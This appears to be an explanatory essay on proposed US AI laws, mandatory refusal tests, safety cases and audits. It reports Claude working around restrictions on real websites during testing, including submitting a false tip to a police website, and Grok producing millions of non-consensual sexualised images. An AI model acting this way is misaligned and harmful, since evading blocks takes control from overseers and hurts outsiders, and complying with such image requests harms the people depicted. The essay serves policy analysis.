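### Three bills in Congress

By early December there were three serious bills. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service. Lori Trahan had also revised the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

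| Plan | Main requirement | Who tests | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI | Models meet safety standards that the government sets | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR | The government approves each advanced model before release | Independent verification organisations | The government, by withholding approval |
| FRONTIER | Developers manage catastrophic risks and undergo outside assessment | Independent verification organisations | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
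| Anthropic's June framework | Developers test for four dangers and publish the results | The developer and an independent evaluator | An agency or a court, depending on the option chosen |
| June executive order | None, as review is voluntary | The federal government | Nobody, under the order itself |

SAFE AI comes closest to a conformance test, because a model would have to meet an official standard before release. It would also apply to models a company uses only internally. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, partly because the government could limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research.

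Its main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. The British hacking tests went from hard to easy in less than half that time.

FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards. Under its July version, an assessor would instead have to decide whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, according to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Two honest assessors could easily disagree about that. A model might speed up drug research and also make a biological attack slightly more likely, and there is no agreed way to compare the two.

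An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model, provisionally for up to 45 days or by a final order for up to 90. A final order could be renewed, but only with a new finding. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. These powers are serious, but they are for emergencies, and a model that was mediocre at refusing dangerous requests would probably not trigger them.

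A separate Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on developers, Stan reports. Such a duty usually requires reasonable precautions, and a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. It can cover hazards that nobody thought to test for, but a developer can't confirm compliance before launch by running a test.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, is much easier to check. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). An inspector could ask for a demonstration, but this would test the company's controls over its own servers and show little about whether it could shut down a copy running somewhere else.

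Whoever does the testing must also have time to finish. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a plan for compulsory testing by CAISI, the US government's testing centre. Under that plan, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. The institute suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since they would have only about five frontier laboratories to cover.

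### Who falls outside

These plans leave out most of the developers that a simple minimum test would cover. Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, said the bill focused "only on the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

FRONTIER's July version applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Any developer of such a model would have to publish a report on it. A company would need an independent verification organisation only if it also had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The regulator could raise these thresholds but not lower them.

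Anthropic would start with a threshold of 10^25 training operations and cover only companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. It acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

Suppose a company with 40 employees adapts an open model, removes most of its refusals and makes $10 million a year selling it as a chatbot. Neither plan's outside assessment would apply to it. That is reasonable if the worry is a new ability to design viruses, which will probably appear first in the largest models, but much less reasonable if the worry is a chatbot that answers requests nearly every other company's chatbot refuses.

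### The case for a floor

The argument for mandatory tests assumes that some developers skip basic safeguards, and there is evidence for this. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, two leading American chatbots refused every dangerous request, while DeepSeek V3.2 answered many of them. Some of that gap may reflect different views about borderline requests, so a mandatory test would need to include only clearly dangerous ones. But if all developers already passed such a test easily, requiring it would change very little.

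Another argument for mandatory tests is that a clear rule is cheap to enforce, which is true for a chatbot on a public website. A regulator can open an account, send 300 requests and count the refusals, without having to establish what the developer intended or whether it managed risk reasonably. By contrast, enforcing a duty of care might take years of litigation. Testing costs more when testers need legal permission to handle illegal images, or when the model runs only on users' own computers.

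Supporters also say that mandatory minimum tests remove the commercial advantage of skipping safeguards. If one image app refuses to make fake nude images of strangers and its rival agrees, people who want such images will go to the rival. A rule that binds both companies lets the careful one keep its safeguards without losing business. This works only if the regulator can enforce the rule against the rival, which may be abroad or may have put its model online for anyone to download.

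This argument also assumes, though supporters seldom say so, that a refusal stops the person who would do the harm. That is often true when the harm comes from large numbers of casual users, since someone who wants to humiliate a classmate may not bother to learn a jailbreak. A refusal is much less likely to stop someone patient enough to plan a nerve agent attack. A simple refusal test should therefore prevent more bullying and fraud than mass murder, even though weapons requests are the ones everybody agrees models should refuse.

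### The case against

Critics say that the science is too immature for pass marks, an objection that is strongest for dangerous capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, explain that testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. They conclude that nobody should rely on evaluations as the main way to ensure that AI systems are safe.

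Passing a refusal test supports a narrower claim, so most of this objection does not apply. Statisticians can estimate fairly well how often a model refuses a given kind of request without knowing its full abilities, but they can't estimate how much danger remains when it does refuse.

A pass may also mislead buyers. A hospital manager who reads "passed the federal AI safety test" might reasonably think that somebody had checked the chatbot's medical advice. Kingspan's use of a single fire test to sell its insulation invited a similar mistake. An AI law could help by letting developers say only that a model "refuses plain requests for help with weapons", with the date and the version tested, though some buyers will still assume the test covered more than it did.

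**Costs.** In an invented example, a small developer pays $500 to send and grade 3,000 requests by computer, and $2,000 for an expert to check the doubtful answers. If it updates its model every month, testing costs $30,000 a year. OpenAI could easily afford this, but a company with three employees might have to forgo other purchases, such as a new computer. Lawyers and delayed launches could easily cost more than the testing.

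A government could run the test for free and require a retest only after a material change. Exempting small companies would be simpler, but they include some of the developers most likely to lack safeguards. Large companies might push for a more demanding test to keep out competitors, as Leland warned.

Open-weight developers have a harder problem, because anyone can alter their models after release. Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, hosts more than two million models, many of them modified copies. Testing every copy would be impractical, but if the law requires testing only the original, someone can alter it to stop refusing harmful requests and publish the result without a new test.

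Under European guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible as its provider only if the changes used more than about a third of the computing power of the original training. This protects small companies that make ordinary adaptations. But removing a model's refusals usually takes a tiny fraction of that computing power, so the threshold misses the change that a refusal test is meant to detect. A rule based on behaviour would work better. It could require anyone who offers a modified model to the public to keep its refusals intact, however much computing power they used.

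A regulator might instead require a model to keep refusing even after someone deliberately retrains it. Probably no capable open-weight model could pass, so the test would amount to a ban. Lawmakers might want such a ban for the most dangerous models, but they should debate it openly, because it would also take these models away from researchers who study them and from companies that run them to keep their data private. For a less capable model, testing the version as released seems a fair compromise.

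### Judging the developer instead

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, propose certifying a developer's practices and then monitoring the developer continuously. An inspector might ask who can delay a launch, what happens when a test goes badly, and whether anyone reads AI agents' logs. These checks can cover dangers that arise inside the company before there is a product to test.

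Approved procedures don't guarantee a safe product, as the case of PIP's breast implants shows. A developer can have an excellent procedure for reviewing launches and still approve a bad launch. Continuous monitoring should catch more than an annual audit, if the monitor can see the right records and report what it finds.

A safety case is more specific than a certificate of good management. For example, a developer that wants to let an agent use the internet might argue that the agent can't harm outsiders because it can reach only approved websites, those websites don't accept submissions, and a person reviews every blocked action. An assessor can challenge each claim separately. If one of the approved websites has a contact form, the argument fails, and the developer has to fix the problem before running the agent.

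This makes a safety case better than a standard test at handling a new kind of system. But it is also slower, and good assessors are harder to find than people who can score a standard test. Safety cases also face the problem of measurement. If the developer's main argument is that its model is too weak to cause harm, the case rests on the same capability evaluations whose limits Barnett and Thiergart describe.

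A full safety case or process audit might cost small developers much more than a simple test. Proposals for safety cases and audits therefore suit the largest companies but leave open what to require from other developers.

### The pictures from Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. X had just made it easy to edit other people's pictures with Grok, and it posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

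X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and announced further restrictions within a week. Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok by then, and regulators in several countries were investigating.

A simple test would very probably have caught this. The requests were short and needed no jailbreak, and anybody could see from the picture whether Grok had complied. Reuters in effect ran such a test after the new restrictions. Its reporters uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, warning that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of the first 55 requests and 29 of 43 later ones. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same or nearly identical requests.

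The comparison with rivals supports a minimum standard because it shows that refusing was technically possible and already normal. It also shows that public outrage and official investigations had not fully fixed the problem weeks later.

However, if Grok had refused 95% of those requests, enough to pass the invented chatbot test, it might still have made about 150,000 images. A regulator would need a much stricter limit for this hazard. The regulator would also have to test the product and retest it when features changed, since a new image-editing feature could cause the damage even if the underlying model stayed the same.

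Many countries already banned such images, and skeptics can fairly argue that they needed only to enforce the law. But enforcement came after millions of pictures had been made, and a test before launch would have given the regulator a reason to act sooner.

Most American plans for frontier models would have done little in this case, even though Grok's developer is one of the larger AI companies. FRONTIER's July version defined a catastrophe as a single incident causing at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic's four categories do not include sexual abuse. The EU's new ban on systems that produce such images addresses the problem much more directly.

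### Claude and the police website

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions that its model Claude took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during testing or internal use. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

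In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked it as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

A refusal test would almost certainly have missed this, because nobody had asked Claude for anything dangerous. Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025, so any pre-release test was long over. Some of the newer models' actions may have come before the release decision that a pre-deployment test would control.

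A regulator could now test for the same fault by giving an agent a task on a copy of a website, blocking one of the steps, and checking whether the agent stops or finds a way around the block. This test would be worth running, but it would often miss a rare fault. If an agent evades a restriction in one task out of 1,000, there is only about a 26% chance that it will do so at least once in 300 tries. At that rate, a company that runs millions of tasks would still see thousands of evasions.

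The incident also shows that testing can cause harm. If the law required hundreds of developers to test agents, some would be less careful than Anthropic, so the law would need rules on keeping the agents away from real websites.

The alternatives to pass/fail tests would have been more useful. A safety case for the tests would have required an explanation of why Claude could not affect outsiders, and a competent assessor would have asked about live internet access. Continuous monitoring might have found the false tip sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would give companies a financial reason to look for such actions.

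Reporting rules would help only if they covered minor incidents. Anthropic's June framework gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a false tip in a spam folder would not qualify. To learn how agents go wrong before somebody is hurt, an agency would have to ask for reports of near misses too, as aviation regulators do.
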